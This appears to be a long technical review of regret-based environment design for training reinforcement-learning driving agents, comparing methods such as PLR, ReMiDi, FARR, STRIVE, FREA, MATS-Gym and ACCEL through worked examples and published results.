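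Adding an opponent to an empty track can make a level unwinnable, much as a blocked exit does. If winning means finishing first, even a student that drives well may have no chance against a much faster car. Racing cars are still a poor substitute for ordinary traffic, which has to give way, obey signals and share the road with people who aren't competing.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* adds black ice to the racing task. The student cannot see the ice in its image, so it must choose its speed based partly on how common ice has been in training. A designer that selects difficult tracks will tend to select icy ones, so the student may learn to expect ice far more often than it will encounter it after training.

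Suppose that one track in ten is icy, and that the student must choose a speed before it can tell. The returns are invented.

| Speed | Dry track | Icy track | Average with 10% ice | Average with 50% ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 900 | 100 | 820 | 500 |
| Slow | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

If half of the training tracks are icy, driving slowly gives the higher average score, so the student learns to drive slowly everywhere. Under the true conditions, this loses 220 points per track. Although every training track is winnable, the designer's choice of tracks has changed the student's estimate of a risk it cannot see.

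Better estimates of regret would not remove this effect. Driving fast has a regret of 500 on ice, because a driver who knew about the ice would slow down and score 600. Driving slowly has a regret of 300 on a dry track. If the student has to choose one speed, minimax regret therefore favours the slow one, however common ice is. Some engineers would welcome that caution, particularly if a skid could kill someone, while others would want the car to drive according to how often ice occurs.

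The paper's solution, called SAMPLR, lets the designer keep choosing difficult tracks but corrects what the student learns from them. The training program works out how likely ice would be under real conditions, given what the student has observed so far, and bases the learning signal on that probability instead of on the designer's choice. This correction requires knowing how often the hidden condition really occurs and having a simulator that can produce matching outcomes. Weather records might supply the frequency of ice, but it would be harder to find out how often drivers at a junction ignore a red light.

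## When regret estimates favour scenarios nobody can win, 2022 to 2024

On the icy tracks, the designer's choices skewed the student's estimate of how common ice was. Chance and hidden information can also lead the designer to keep choosing levels where the student has nothing left to learn. The evidence for this comes from mazes, guessing games and simulated robots. Two driving studies check directly whether a car could have escaped a dangerous scenario. Neither trained a driver by reinforcement learning, so they provide evidence about the scenarios but not about what a student would learn from them.

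### One crossing in twenty

Suppose traffic at a junction is so erratic that even the best driver crosses in only 1 in 20 attempts. Crossing scores 1 and anything else scores 0. A student that already drives as well as possible has an expected return of 0.05, the same as the best policy, so its true regret is 0. The junction can be won with luck, but practice cannot improve the student's results there.

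MaxMC subtracts the student's predicted return from its best return so far. At this junction, the student has a slightly better than even chance of crossing at least once in its first 14 attempts. After one crossing, its best return stays at 1 and MaxMC is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. At the dense junction described earlier, where the student averages 0.30 and the best policy averages 0.85, MaxMC would be 0.55 if the student's best return so far was 0.85. PLR would therefore rank the dense junction lower, even though it is the only one of the two where the student can improve.

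PAIRED's estimate is less misleading here. If its two drivers are equally good and make four attempts each, the antagonist crosses at least once about 19% of the time, so estimated regret averages 0.19 − 0.05 = 0.14.

Errors in the student's value function add to the problem. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) suspect that these errors made MaxMC and positive value loss scores noisy in a robot navigation task where the robot saw little of its surroundings.

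Making the traffic repeatable does not solve the problem. Many simulators use a random seed, a number that fixes every chance event in an episode. If the seed is part of the level, the erratic junction becomes many levels, each with its own fixed traffic. Suppose a gap opens at one of 20 moments, and the student must commit to a moment before seeing any sign of the gap. For any one seed, the best policy goes at the right moment and scores 1. The student cannot see the seed, so it averages 0.05 across the seeds. Its true regret is now 0.95, the same as the MaxMC score, but it still cannot raise its average.

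### Regret that practice cannot remove

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* describes irreducible regret, which arises when two levels look the same to the student but require different actions. The paper's example is a T-shaped maze with a hidden goal at one end of the crossbar. Reaching the goal scores 1 and going the wrong way scores −1. A driving agent would face the same problem if it had to choose between two lanes before a bend that hid a blockage in one of them.

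Each of these levels can be won by a policy that always turns in the correct direction for that level, but no single policy succeeds on both. Tossing a coin minimises the worst-case regret, with an average return of 0 and a regret of 1 on each level. In the paper's example, the other levels are ordinary mazes with a best return of at most 0.9. Even a student that fails all of them has a regret of at most 0.9 on each, so a designer with perfect information keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes.

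The minimax regret guarantee still holds in this case, but it is weak. The smallest possible worst-case regret is 1, so a student that solves all the ordinary mazes and one that solves none both count as minimax regret policies. Better regret estimates would not help. *Refining Minimax Regret* suggests that irreducible regret has been less of a problem in practice partly because current estimates are imperfect. SAMPLR, the correction for hidden ice, would not help either if the designer no longer chooses any ordinary levels.

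The paper's remedy trains the student in stages:

1. A designer and a student train until they reach a minimax regret policy.
2. The student's behaviour is then fixed in every situation it could meet on the levels that designer chose.
3. A new designer chooses from the remaining levels, and the student learns only in situations that could not have arisen before.
4. The process repeats until the designers have covered every level.

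At equilibrium, each new stage leaves regret unchanged on the levels already covered and cannot raise the worst-case regret on the rest, because the student can always keep its old policy. In the driving example, the first designer would choose the two blocked-lane levels. Once the student had settled on a coin toss there, the next designer would have to choose a level that looked different, such as an open junction.

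The practical version, ReMiDi, runs robust PLR with a series of replay buffers. It keeps a level out of a new buffer if everything the student sees and does there matches what it sees and does on a level in an earlier buffer. The main maze experiment sampled T-shaped and ordinary mazes with equal probability and calculated exact regret from the shortest route to the goal. Robust PLR soon trained almost entirely on T-shaped mazes and did poorly on unfamiliar ordinary ones. ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes and solved more of the test mazes than either robust PLR or a minimax adversary.

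A guessing game with 64 levers shows the failure more clearly. The designer chooses whether to reveal the correct lever, and hiding it makes the rewards and penalties ten times larger. Both methods succeeded about once in 64 attempts when the answer was hidden, which is the best possible rate. ReMiDi always chose correctly when the answer was visible, but robust PLR failed because it had almost never been trained with a visible answer.

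These experiments also included a fairer comparison with minimax than the 2021 maze study did. The minimax adversary used the same random generator and replay system as robust PLR, but replayed the levels with the lowest returns. In a test with simulated robots, some levels required the robot to walk despite disturbances to its movements, and others required guessing the sign of an action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table gives average returns for walking without disturbances, over ten training runs.

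| Robot | Robust PLR | Minimax adversary | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Regret had no advantage over minimax on any of the four robots, because both designers trained the student mainly on the guessing levels. The researchers deliberately built these tasks to contain irreducible regret, which they say has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. The results show that the failure is possible, but not how often it would occur in driving. Driving does involve many hidden hazards, such as a pedestrian behind a parked lorry, and a large crash penalty could give levels with such hazards the highest regret.

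ReMiDi would be harder to use in traffic. It requires checking whether a situation could have arisen on an earlier level, which is easy in a maze where nothing happens by chance. With unpredictable drivers, it would need another model to estimate how likely that was.

### A penalty for infeasible levels

Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, kept the minimax adversary but penalised it for choosing levels that were too hard for any policy. Their method, FARR, counts a level as feasible if

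U(π*_θ, θ) ≥ λ,

where U(π*_θ, θ) is the best achievable expected return on the level and λ is a threshold set by the researcher. On a feasible level, the adversary still gains by lowering the student's return. On an infeasible one, it receives a penalty larger than anything it could lose on a feasible level. Lanier and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this game are also equilibria of an ordinary minimax game in which someone has already removed every infeasible level. FARR therefore automates the list of permitted scenarios that earlier researchers had to write by hand.

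With λ = 0.5, the dense junction passes because its best expected return is 0.85. The erratic junction fails at 0.05, and a single lucky crossing does not change this because the test uses the average return.

FARR estimates the best return on each candidate level by training a separate agent, called an evaluator, on that level. In each round, it trains a new student policy, adds three random levels with their evaluators, and computes an equilibrium mixture of the policies and levels found so far. The researchers used the same procedure for a minimax adversary and a regret-maximising designer, using the evaluators' returns as the best returns when calculating regret. The comparison therefore tests regret with a much better estimate than MaxMC gives.

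The first test was Lava World, a small platform surrounded by lava. The adversary hides a goal, possibly in the lava, and the student has 20 steps to find it. The student loses 1 point for each step that doesn't reach the goal, and entering lava ends the episode with a reward of −15 even if the goal is there. With λ set at −10, only goals on the platform are feasible.

The minimax adversary learned to put every goal in the lava, and its student learned to jump in immediately. Domain randomization produced a student that did the same, because most possible goals were in lava. The regret designer chose mostly platform goals but also some in lava. FARR's student had the highest worst-case return on platform goals.

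This is direct evidence that a regret designer can choose unwinnable levels even with good estimates, although it comes from a small grid, not driving. The likely reason is that some failures score worse than others, as with the crash penalties described earlier. When the goal is in lava, searching the platform for all 20 steps scores −20 and jumping into the lava immediately scores about −15, so searching has a regret of about 5. The regret designer still chose such levels much less often than the minimax adversary.

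Lanier and colleagues also tested three simulated robots, using three values of the threshold λ for each. The adversary chose the pattern of forces that pushed on the robot's body. The minimax adversary consistently chose forces that made the task impossible, and its students failed to learn. The researchers identify two of the nine settings where regret also gave robust results: the highest λ for the half-cheetah and the highest for the hopper. In the other seven, regret left the student vulnerable to some feasible pattern of forces.

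These tests measured success by the student's lowest return on any feasible level. This favours FARR, which is designed to raise that return, whereas a regret designer is built to reduce the largest shortfall. A different measure might have narrowed the gap.

FARR can also waste training on levels that pass its test. Suppose λ is 0.5, and both the student and the best policy average 0.55 at one junction. At the dense junction, the student averages 0.60 and the best policy 0.85. The adversary picks the first junction because the student's return is lower there, although the student can improve only at the second. The two blocked-lane levels would also pass, since each has a policy that wins it.

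### Searching for an escape route

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) describes STRIVE, a method that generates collision scenarios and then tests each one. STRIVE starts with eight seconds of recorded traffic from the nuScenes dataset. It leaves the first two seconds unchanged and adjusts the other vehicles' movements over the next six until one of them hits the car under test. A model trained on real traffic discourages implausible behaviour.

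STRIVE then holds the other vehicles close to their new paths and searches for a path that would have kept the tested car on the road and out of a collision. The search extends two seconds past the end of the scenario, so that the path does not leave the car where a crash is unavoidable. If STRIVE finds no such path, it discards the scenario.

Rempe and colleagues used STRIVE to try to cause collisions with two planners, the programs that choose a car's path. One replayed the recorded drive without reacting to traffic. The other followed lanes by fixed rules and reacted to traffic, but could not change lanes. STRIVE caused a collision in 43.7% of the scenes it tried with the replayed drive, and found a path that would have avoided the collision in 82.4% of those cases. For the rule-based planner, the figures were 27.4% and 86.8%.

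The baseline adjusted the acceleration and steering of one preselected car, without the traffic model. Rempe and colleagues compared the two methods on scenes where both had caused a collision with the replayed drive. They found an escape in 83.5% of STRIVE's scenarios and 73.4% of the baseline's. Realistic traffic therefore left an escape more often, but they still found none in about one in six of STRIVE's scenarios.

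Those failures occurred even though Rempe and colleagues had removed scenes in which the tested car barely moved and had discouraged attacks from behind. Collisions from behind still had the highest rate of failed searches. They resemble the cases in Corso and colleagues' study in which pedestrians walked up to a stopped car.

When the researchers tuned the rule-based planner on these scenarios, most of the head-on and rear collisions happened under every setting they tried. The planner could not leave its lane, so it could not win these scenarios even if another car could have swerved. PAIRED handles this differently because its antagonist has the same controls as the student and would fail too.

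Tuning on a mix of ordinary and generated scenarios reduced the planner's collision rate on held-out generated scenarios from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it on ordinary ones from 4.6% to 6.0%. Adding a separate set of parameters for dangerous moments kept the ordinary rate at 4.6% and reduced the generated rate to 54.3%. The study did not compare this with tuning on unfiltered scenarios, so it does not show how much the winnability test helped.

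### Keeping adversarial cars within limits

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, applied a winnability test while the adversary was driving instead of afterwards. They estimated the car's largest feasible region, the set of situations from which some way of driving would avoid a collision. For a situation s, they define

V(s) = min over π of max over t of h(s_t),

where h is −1 when every other vehicle is farther away than a safety distance, and a positive number when one is too close. The maximum picks out the worst moment of a drive, and the minimum picks the policy whose worst moment is least bad. If V(s) is 0 or less, at least one policy stays safe throughout.

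A network learned V from recordings of safe and unsafe drives by several driving programs. Chen and colleagues then trained adversarial cars in CARLA. The adversaries learned to interfere with the tested car while it was inside the feasible region, and to reduce the danger once it had left the region or was about to leave.

The FREA paper compares its method with KING, an earlier method that adjusts the other vehicles' movements directly, and with two learned adversaries. One had no feasibility limit, and the other received a fixed penalty whenever the tested car left the feasible region. All four methods attacked the same expert driving program at junctions in two simulated towns, although the paper reports KING's results for only one town.

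| Adversary | Collisions, Town05 | Infeasible ratio, Town05 | Collisions, Town02 | Infeasible ratio, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING | 76.7% | 66.0% | – | – |
| No feasibility limit | 37.5% | 35.6% | 30.0% | 51.2% |
| Fixed penalty | 11.3% | 34.9% | 24.3% | 45.4% |
| FREA | 5.0% | 31.1% | 5.7% | 27.2% |

FREA caused far fewer collisions than the others, while still producing more near misses than ordinary simulated traffic. But the study doesn't include the share of scenarios that were solvable, so it can't be compared directly with STRIVE's figures. The closest measure is the infeasible ratio, which fell much less than the collision rate did in Town05. This may be because FREA's cars backed off after creating a dangerous situation, which would prevent a crash without keeping the tested car inside the feasible region.

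The ratio's name suggests that it relies on the same learned region that guided the adversary. If so, it is also not an independent check. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the region changed with the training settings, which they attribute mainly to limited data. Neither they nor Rempe and colleagues compared their method with a regret-based designer.

### What a winnability test costs

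STRIVE's test can prove that a scenario has an escape route, at least in the simulator, but a failed search does not prove that no route exists. The search may get stuck, or miss an emergency swerve that looks unlike normal driving. The winnable scenarios it fails to solve are probably among the hardest, and a good student may need them most. FARR has the same weakness. If its evaluator averages only 0.4 at the dense junction and λ is 0.5, FARR penalises the adversary for choosing a junction the student should practise.

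A solvability test can also pass scenarios that no driver could reliably escape in time. STRIVE looks for an escape with the other cars' movements already known, whereas a driver on the road has to act before knowing what they will do.

The amount of computing needed varies widely. STRIVE took six to seven minutes to generate a scenario with ten vehicles on one graphics card, not counting the search for an escape. At that rate, filling a buffer of 4,000 levels, the size used in the 2021 maze experiments, would take about 18 days. FARR's evaluators for the robots each trained for 6 or 7 million steps. FREA does most of its computing in advance, when it learns the feasible region, but first needs recordings that cover enough dangerous situations.

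PLR needs no separate planner, threshold or collection of recordings, and it can score a level after one episode. The trade-off is errors such as its regret estimate of 0.95 at the erratic junction. An evaluator would correct that error because its average return there would also be 0.05, making the estimated regret 0. Anyone able to run FARR's test could therefore use the same evaluators to measure regret more accurately.

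FARR's threshold would still remove some levels that accurate regret estimates would allow, such as those with goals in lava. A designer could apply the threshold first and then rank the remaining levels by regret, but Lanier and colleagues did not test this combination.

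## Generating intersection and merging scenarios, 2024 to 2025

STRIVE and FREA checked whether a car could escape from dangerous traffic, but neither study trained a driver by reinforcement learning. Two other studies used estimated regret to choose junctions for training drivers in CARLA, without checking whether any driver could get through them. A third study of junctions replaced regret with a difficulty setting. All three junction studies are driving experiments with other traffic, although one builds on ACCEL, a method originally tested on mazes and a walking robot.

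### A designer with five settings

Brunnbauer and colleagues built MATS-Gym, a framework for training one or more driving agents in CARLA. It reads scenarios written in Scenic, a language that lets the writer leave some values open, such as how many cars approach a junction. A designer can then treat these values as free parameters.

The MATS-Gym paper claims the first use of regret-based design algorithms in autonomous driving. That seems true for driving in traffic, though Jiang and colleagues trained a simulated racing car this way in 2021. Abouelazm and colleagues cite an automatic curriculum for junctions from 2018 that involved a single other car and adjusted only a starting position. They call it the only automatic curriculum for driving they know of, although MATS-Gym had appeared the year before their paper.

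MATS-Gym's designer is a variant of REPAIRED, which combines a learned designer with a replay buffer. One round runs like this:

1. A random decision selects either a new junction from the designer or an old one from the buffer.
2. The student drives the junction and learns from the run in both cases.
3. The program estimates regret with MaxMC and updates the junction's score in the buffer.
4. If the junction was new, a black-box optimiser receives its settings and score, and uses them to propose later junctions.

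A black-box optimiser tries settings and records which ones score well, without needing information about how the settings produce the score. Here it chooses the five free parameters listed earlier, from the student's route to whether other cars obey the lights. This search is much smaller than placing every wall of a maze, a task that PAIRED's designer often learned slowly.

The variant also drops the antagonist, leaving only the student to train. This saves computing time but, as with PLR, the student's own record is then the only evidence of whether a junction can be solved. The optimiser learns only from the scores of new junctions, and for these the record contains only the runs the student has just finished.

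Brunnbauer and colleagues trained their students for 150,000 steps, compared with 5 million for the racing students of 2021. They used three random seeds and tested the students on 12 held-out scenarios with different manoeuvres and numbers of cars. If the simulator ran at 0.05 seconds per tick, as in the paper's other experiment, 150,000 steps amount to between 2 and 21 hours of driving, depending on how long the car held each action.

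The designer soon moved towards straight crossings with fewer and more careful cars. The student's returns during training rose above those under PLR and domain randomization, but easier junctions would produce higher returns even if the student drove no better. On the held-out scenarios, the three methods performed about equally well at first, but later in training performance dropped less with the new designer and with PLR than with domain randomization.

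This is modest support for regret-based design. With only three seeds, chance could have strongly affected the results, and PLR, which doesn't train a designer, also had the later advantage.

### Why the easy junctions scored well

Exact regret would produce this move towards easier junctions early in training, just as it favours short mazes for a beginner. The best possible return is likely to be highest where no traffic delays a good driver.

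However, the formula in the MATS-Gym paper could produce the same move for a worse reason. It is the version of MaxMC that averages over every step, which gives a high regret estimate even for a perfect driver when the driver earns reward throughout the drive, as it does here.

The invented returns below show how large this effect could be. They assume that the student gets the same return every time and predicts it correctly, that the car earns reward at a constant rate while it moves, and that later rewards are not discounted. At the blocked exit, the car drives for a quarter of the episode and waits for the rest.

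| Junction | Student's return | Best possible return | True regret | Averaged MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, student crosses | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Dense traffic, student crashes | 30 | 90 | 60 | 15 |
| Blocked exit, student waits | 40 | 40 | 0 | 35 |

The dense junction gets the lowest score, even though it is the only one where this student has anything to learn. The blocked exit scores more than twice as high. Using only the prediction at the start of the drive would give all three junctions a score of 0, which corrects the false regret at the empty and blocked junctions but still misses the real regret at the dense one.

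A designer using exact regret would return the student to harder junctions once it had mastered the easy ones, but one using the averaged score might keep it on easy ones. Brunnbauer and colleagues report the shift to easier junctions but no later shift back, possibly because their runs were too short. They also found higher average regret in their designer's buffer than in PLR's, but this comparison is inconclusive because they measured regret with the same estimate that the designer was meant to raise.

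A minimax adversary with these five settings would presumably have chosen left turns through fast, dense traffic that ignores the lights. The designer in MATS-Gym instead favoured easy junctions, but this does not show that it can identify impossible ones.

### Editing levels that already work

With five settings, a designer might find useful junctions by trial and error. A scenario that specifies each car's position, destination and speed has far more parameters, so random draws are less likely to produce combinations that suit a particular student. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proposed ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which makes small changes to levels that have already scored well.

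In ACCEL, as in robust PLR, the student learns only from replayed levels. After the student has practised on a level, an editor makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing a wall. The student drives the edited version without learning from it, and the program stores that version if its positive value loss is high enough. In the maze tests, ACCEL began with empty rooms, so complicated mazes could appear only as successful edits built up.

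The method assumes that regret changes smoothly, so that a small edit to a high-regret level usually gives another high-regret level. In traffic, a single edit could break this assumption. In the earlier example of a dense junction with one usable gap, the student's regret was 0.55, and parking a lorry across the exit would reduce it to 0. If the student's predictions are accurate, the edited level should also score low and stay out of the buffer, so the method would waste one drive but would not generate more levels from the blocked one.

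ACCEL keeps robust PLR's guarantee at equilibrium, which again assumes exact regret instead of an estimate.

Students trained with ACCEL did well in unfamiliar mazes. In mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than any in training, they succeeded in 53% of attempts, compared with 25% for PLR. Students trained with the other methods, including the minimax adversary, failed in these larger mazes. For the standard test mazes, the researchers reused the minimax and PAIRED results from the 2021 experiments instead of training new students, so those comparisons are less controlled.

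The second task gives a more recent comparison with minimax. A simulated two-legged robot had to walk over stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground, with eight parameters for the designer to set. Over ten training runs, ACCEL's students achieved close to 75% of the best performance on the researchers' scale, almost three times as much as PLR's. The minimax adversary, PAIRED and domain randomization all did worse than PLR. Many of the possible levels were of little use for learning, and the researchers suggest that students on such levels may have learned to stand still to avoid a 100-point penalty for falling, much as a driving agent might learn never to enter a junction.

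POET, an earlier evolutionary method for the same robot, also searched for levels with low returns, but kept only those with returns between 50 and 300, a range set by hand to exclude levels that were too hard or too easy. The minimax adversary in the ACCEL experiments searched for low-return levels without such a range, and its students struggled. ACCEL also had no such range, but produced levels about as complicated as POET's.

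This is reasonable evidence that a regret estimate can replace that kind of limit, but it doesn't isolate the effect of regret because ACCEL also benefited from editing. Adding editing to PLR improved performance in both tasks, and starting from simple levels helped the walking robot further.

### Actors on a road graph

Abouelazm and colleagues adapted ACCEL to junctions without traffic lights in CARLA. They represent the road as a graph, with points called nodes at equal intervals along the road and connections called edges between them. Each node can hold the student, another road user or an obstacle, or be empty. Edges show which node comes next and which lie to the left or right, so the program can find the destinations a vehicle could reach by road.

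A random generator chooses a road layout, gives the student a starting node and a destination, and adds the other actors. Each moving actor gets a destination, a desired speed and an offset from the centre of its lane. The other vehicles have to steer around obstacles such as parked cars and rubbish containers.

The editor can make three kinds of change to a stored junction:

- move the student's destination
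- change an actor's type or attributes, such as its speed or shape
- add an actor to an empty node, or remove one

The buffer holds up to 1,000 scenarios and starts half full of random ones, whereas ACCEL's maze experiments started with simple ones. In 80% of rounds, the student trains on stored scenarios, and the editor then changes them. In the other 20%, the student drives new random scenarios without learning from them. Positive value loss, which estimates regret, gets 70% of the weight in choosing what to replay, and time since the last visit gets 30%. The 2021 racing experiments used the opposite weights.

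The student receives a 256 by 256 pixel image from a forward camera and measurements of its own speed and acceleration. It outputs a desired speed and sideways position in the lane. Unlike the student in MATS-Gym, it has no view from above, so a parked van can block its view.

Abouelazm and colleagues describe positive value loss as low for scenarios that are too simple or too challenging. That holds if the student's predictions are accurate, but a student that sees the road through one camera may often mispredict, which affects the regret estimate. This study sets λ to 0.9, as in the earlier example, where a blocked exit received a positive score because the obstruction came into view late.

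### Results at unfamiliar junctions

The researchers compared the curriculum with training on a fixed set of scenarios and with domain randomization, which appears as "random" in the tables below. They tested the final students at junctions held out from training. Traffic density is the number of actors, including obstacles, divided by the maximum the scenario allows.

| Traffic density | Success: fixed | Success: random | Success: curriculum | Collisions: fixed | Collisions: random | Collisions: curriculum |
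|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 71% | 80% | 53% | 29% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 31% | 55% | 68% | 67% | 45% | 32% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 35% | 56% | 83% | 65% | 44% |

The curriculum had the highest success rate at every density. It led to about 30% fewer collisions than random training at all three densities. Its lead in success rate grew from 9 percentage points at half density to 21 at full density because there were more collisions to prevent in heavier traffic.

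The curriculum student was also slightly faster than the random one, averaging 2.27 metres per second at full density compared with 1.95, so it didn't avoid crashes simply by slowing down. The student trained on fixed scenarios drove closest to the target speed of 3 metres per second and crashed most often.

The results describe one final policy for each method, so the published spread in rewards and route progress shows variation between test scenarios, not between training runs. Even so, a gap of 21 percentage points is large, and the curriculum student was also ahead at every earlier stage the researchers tested.

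| Student updates | Density 0.75: random | Density 0.75: curriculum | Density 1.0: random | Density 1.0: curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 million | 25% | 58% | 12% | 50% |
| 1.25 million | 14% | 57% | 4% | 37% |
| 1.50 million | 39% | 65% | 29% | 51% |
| 1.75 million | 43% | 66% | 38% | 51% |
| 2.00 million | 55% | 68% | 35% | 56% |

At both densities, the curriculum student was more successful after 1 million updates than the random student was after 2 million. The random student's results also fluctuated more, falling to 4% at full density before recovering.

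The curriculum's advantage may be much smaller when measured in simulator time, because the student also drives new and edited scenarios without learning from them. If each replayed scenario produces one edited version and all drives last equally long, the student learns from only 4 of every 9 drives, so total driving is 2.25 times the driving it learns from. If the update counts leave out the drives without learning, 1 million curriculum updates take slightly more simulation than 2 million random ones. On that fairer comparison, the curriculum would nearly tie at a density of 0.75 (58% to 55%) and still lead clearly at full density (50% to 35%).

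Abouelazm and colleagues also counted the actors in the training scenarios. Under the curriculum, the number rose gradually, with occasional falls, and eventually exceeded the average under random choice. In the MATS-Gym study, by contrast, the reported shift was towards lighter traffic. The two studies used different regret estimates, rewards and training lengths, so it is hard to say which caused the difference.

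*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies as showing that these methods speed up training in CARLA. The road-graph study supports this claim, subject to the question about simulator time. The claim seems generous for MATS-Gym, because performance on the held-out scenarios was similar early in training, when faster learning should have been visible.

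The road-graph study did not include PLR without the editor, so it can't show how much of the gain came from editing and how much from replaying high-scoring junctions.

### Traffic that ranges from helpful to hostile

A few weeks after presenting the road-graph curriculum, the same research group tried controlling what the other cars do at each moment instead of where they start. Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving*, trained the surrounding cars by reinforcement learning and gave them a cooperation setting c, from 1 for the most helpful to −1 for the most hostile. Apart from a small minimum weight on each part, a car's reward is

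(1 − K)(1 − |c|) × its own driving reward + K × c × the student's driving reward,

where K is close to 1 near the student and falls towards 0 with distance. A nearby car with c = 1 gains when the student does well. When c = 0, cars look after themselves. When c = −1, a nearby car gains when the student does badly, which makes it close to a minimax adversary.

The student's success rate, not its regret, determines when the traffic gets harder. The program makes the traffic one step more hostile when the success rate is above 75%, eases it when the rate is below 25%, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The student also has a 30% chance of practising at an easier setting, so that it does not forget what it has learned.

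This rule can move a student away from a setting where almost every junction is impossible, but it works less well when only some are. If half the junctions had no way through, a perfect driver would succeed half the time, so the rule would keep that driver at the same setting with nothing left to learn.

The researchers compared a student trained this way with one trained in CARLA's ordinary rule-based traffic, testing both on three unfamiliar junctions. The remaining runs ended when a car left the road.

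| Test traffic | Success: curriculum | Success: rule-based | Collisions: curriculum | Collisions: rule-based | Timeouts: curriculum | Timeouts: rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's rules | 72% | 76% | 21% | 3% | 0% | 18% |
| Helpful, c = 1 | 65% | 43% | 31% | 38% | 4% | 18% |
| Self-interested, c = 0 | 45% | 47% | 53% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Hostile, c = −1 | 40% | 41% | 58% | 59% | 0% | 0% |

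The curriculum student succeeded clearly more often only when the other cars were helpful. In other traffic, it drove faster and usually covered more of its route, but succeeded slightly less often. In ordinary traffic, it had seven times as many collisions, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of its driving there as safer. Its average reward there was also lower, at 0.16 compared with 0.59.

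The researchers object that the rule-based student exploits the simulation by waiting until every other car has left the junction. This would frustrate other drivers on a real road, but it shows that a patient driver can get through many of these junctions. Cars disappear once they reach their destinations, crash or leave the road, so the way often clears. It may not clear when the other cars are helpful, because most of them stay still to let the student through. This could explain why the rule-based student ran out of time in 18% of those tests.

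Hostile traffic was not much harder for the student than self-interested traffic. The curriculum student's success rate was 65% with helpful traffic, 45% with self-interested traffic and 40% with fully hostile traffic. In another version of the training, which did not recheck the student's level each time the traffic policy changed, success was higher with hostile cars (45%, c = −1) than with self-interested ones (40%, c = 0). The study did not test a student trained only against hostile cars, so it can't show whether the gradual approach worked better than training against a minimax adversary.

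### Highway merges

No published study appears to have used regret to generate highway merges or on-ramps. Researchers have trained driving agents to merge, but they used simpler methods to choose the traffic.

*MAPPO-PIS* (2024) uses difficulty levels set by hand. Its easy mode has one to three cooperating autonomous cars and one to three human-driven ones, and its hard mode has three to six of each. Training on easier traffic first speeds up learning in the hard mode. *Autonomous vehicle decision and control through reinforcement learning with traffic flow randomization* (2024) trains on randomised traffic flows, which this report classes as domain randomization. Its merging car takes account of five vehicles, including its own projection onto the main road. Huang and colleagues tested their game, in which the players are less strictly opposed, on merging in 2022, but their adversary did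 not maximise regret.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) comes closest to the vocabulary of regret-based environment design. Its method proposes scenes in which a car must merge into the leftmost lane among constant-speed cars and traffic cones. The paper plots regret, defined as how much a car loses by following an estimated reward function instead of the true one. The scenes help an engineer correct the reward function rather than train a driver. The paper also rates a scene's difficulty by summing the inverse of the distance to each car and cone. This score rises as the gaps close, so a designer that chose scenes by difficulty alone could produce merges that no driver could complete.

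Merging would be a useful test of regret against minimax because a single gap can determine whether the merge is possible. Suppose traffic moves at 25 metres per second and a merging car needs a three-second gap, or 75 metres. If cars follow one another 50 metres apart and none of them yields, no driver can join before the ramp ends. Widening one gap to 80 metres makes the merge possible for a driver that arrives at the right moment. A minimax adversary is rewarded for closing that gap, while exact regret would favour leaving it open. However, an agent early in training might never manage to use the gap, in which case MaxMC and positive value loss would tend to score the two ramps alike.

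Results from intersections can't replace this missing evidence. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) trained a policy only at intersections and then tested it on merging, with 1,000 episodes at each of three difficulty levels. The policy, which controlled the car directly, did not transfer at all because the commands it had learned were unsuitable for the new road layout.

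### How many junctions had a way through

Neither MATS-Gym nor the road-graph study measured how many of its training scenarios were solvable or compared regret with a minimax adversary. Abouelazm and colleagues note as background that designers that minimise the student's performance are known to produce unsolvable environments, but their experiments did not test whether positive value loss avoids this.

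Placing vehicles at valid positions on the road graph does not guarantee a gap between them. Checking the graph confirms that a road leads to the student's destination, but an actor may be blocking that road. Repeating the check after removing every node with a parked obstacle would catch some blocked exits with little extra computation. It would also reject a few exits where a car could squeeze past the obstacle, and it would not show whether moving traffic leaves enough time to cross.

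The success rates put an upper limit on the share of test scenarios that were impossible, because any scenario a student completes must be solvable, at least with some luck. The road-graph student succeeded in 80%, 68% and 56% of tests as density rose, so at most 20%, 32% and 44% of the scenarios were impossible. The true shares could be much lower, because a better driver might complete many of the scenarios the student failed. These limits apply to randomly generated test scenarios, and the curriculum may have chosen a different mix for training.

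All the failures of the curriculum and random students in those tests were collisions, not timeouts. A careful driver would run out of time at a blocked exit, so either the tests contained few blocked exits or the students drove into them. At the target speed of 3 metres per second, a car braking at 0.7g stops in less than a metre once the brakes are on, so most collisions with something straight ahead should have been avoidable. Collisions in which a faster car hit the student may not have been, and the published figures do not separate the two kinds.

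The student's controls also affect which scenarios it can complete. In the other MATS-Gym experiment, four cars learned to share a junction. With coarse driving commands, a built-in controller kept them in their lanes and prevented most crashes, but they often blocked one another and could not finish their routes. With finer control, they crashed often at first, but they could leave their lanes to get round each other, and later in training they completed more of their routes. A designer that estimates regret from a student with coarse commands might therefore reject a junction that the same car could cross with finer control.

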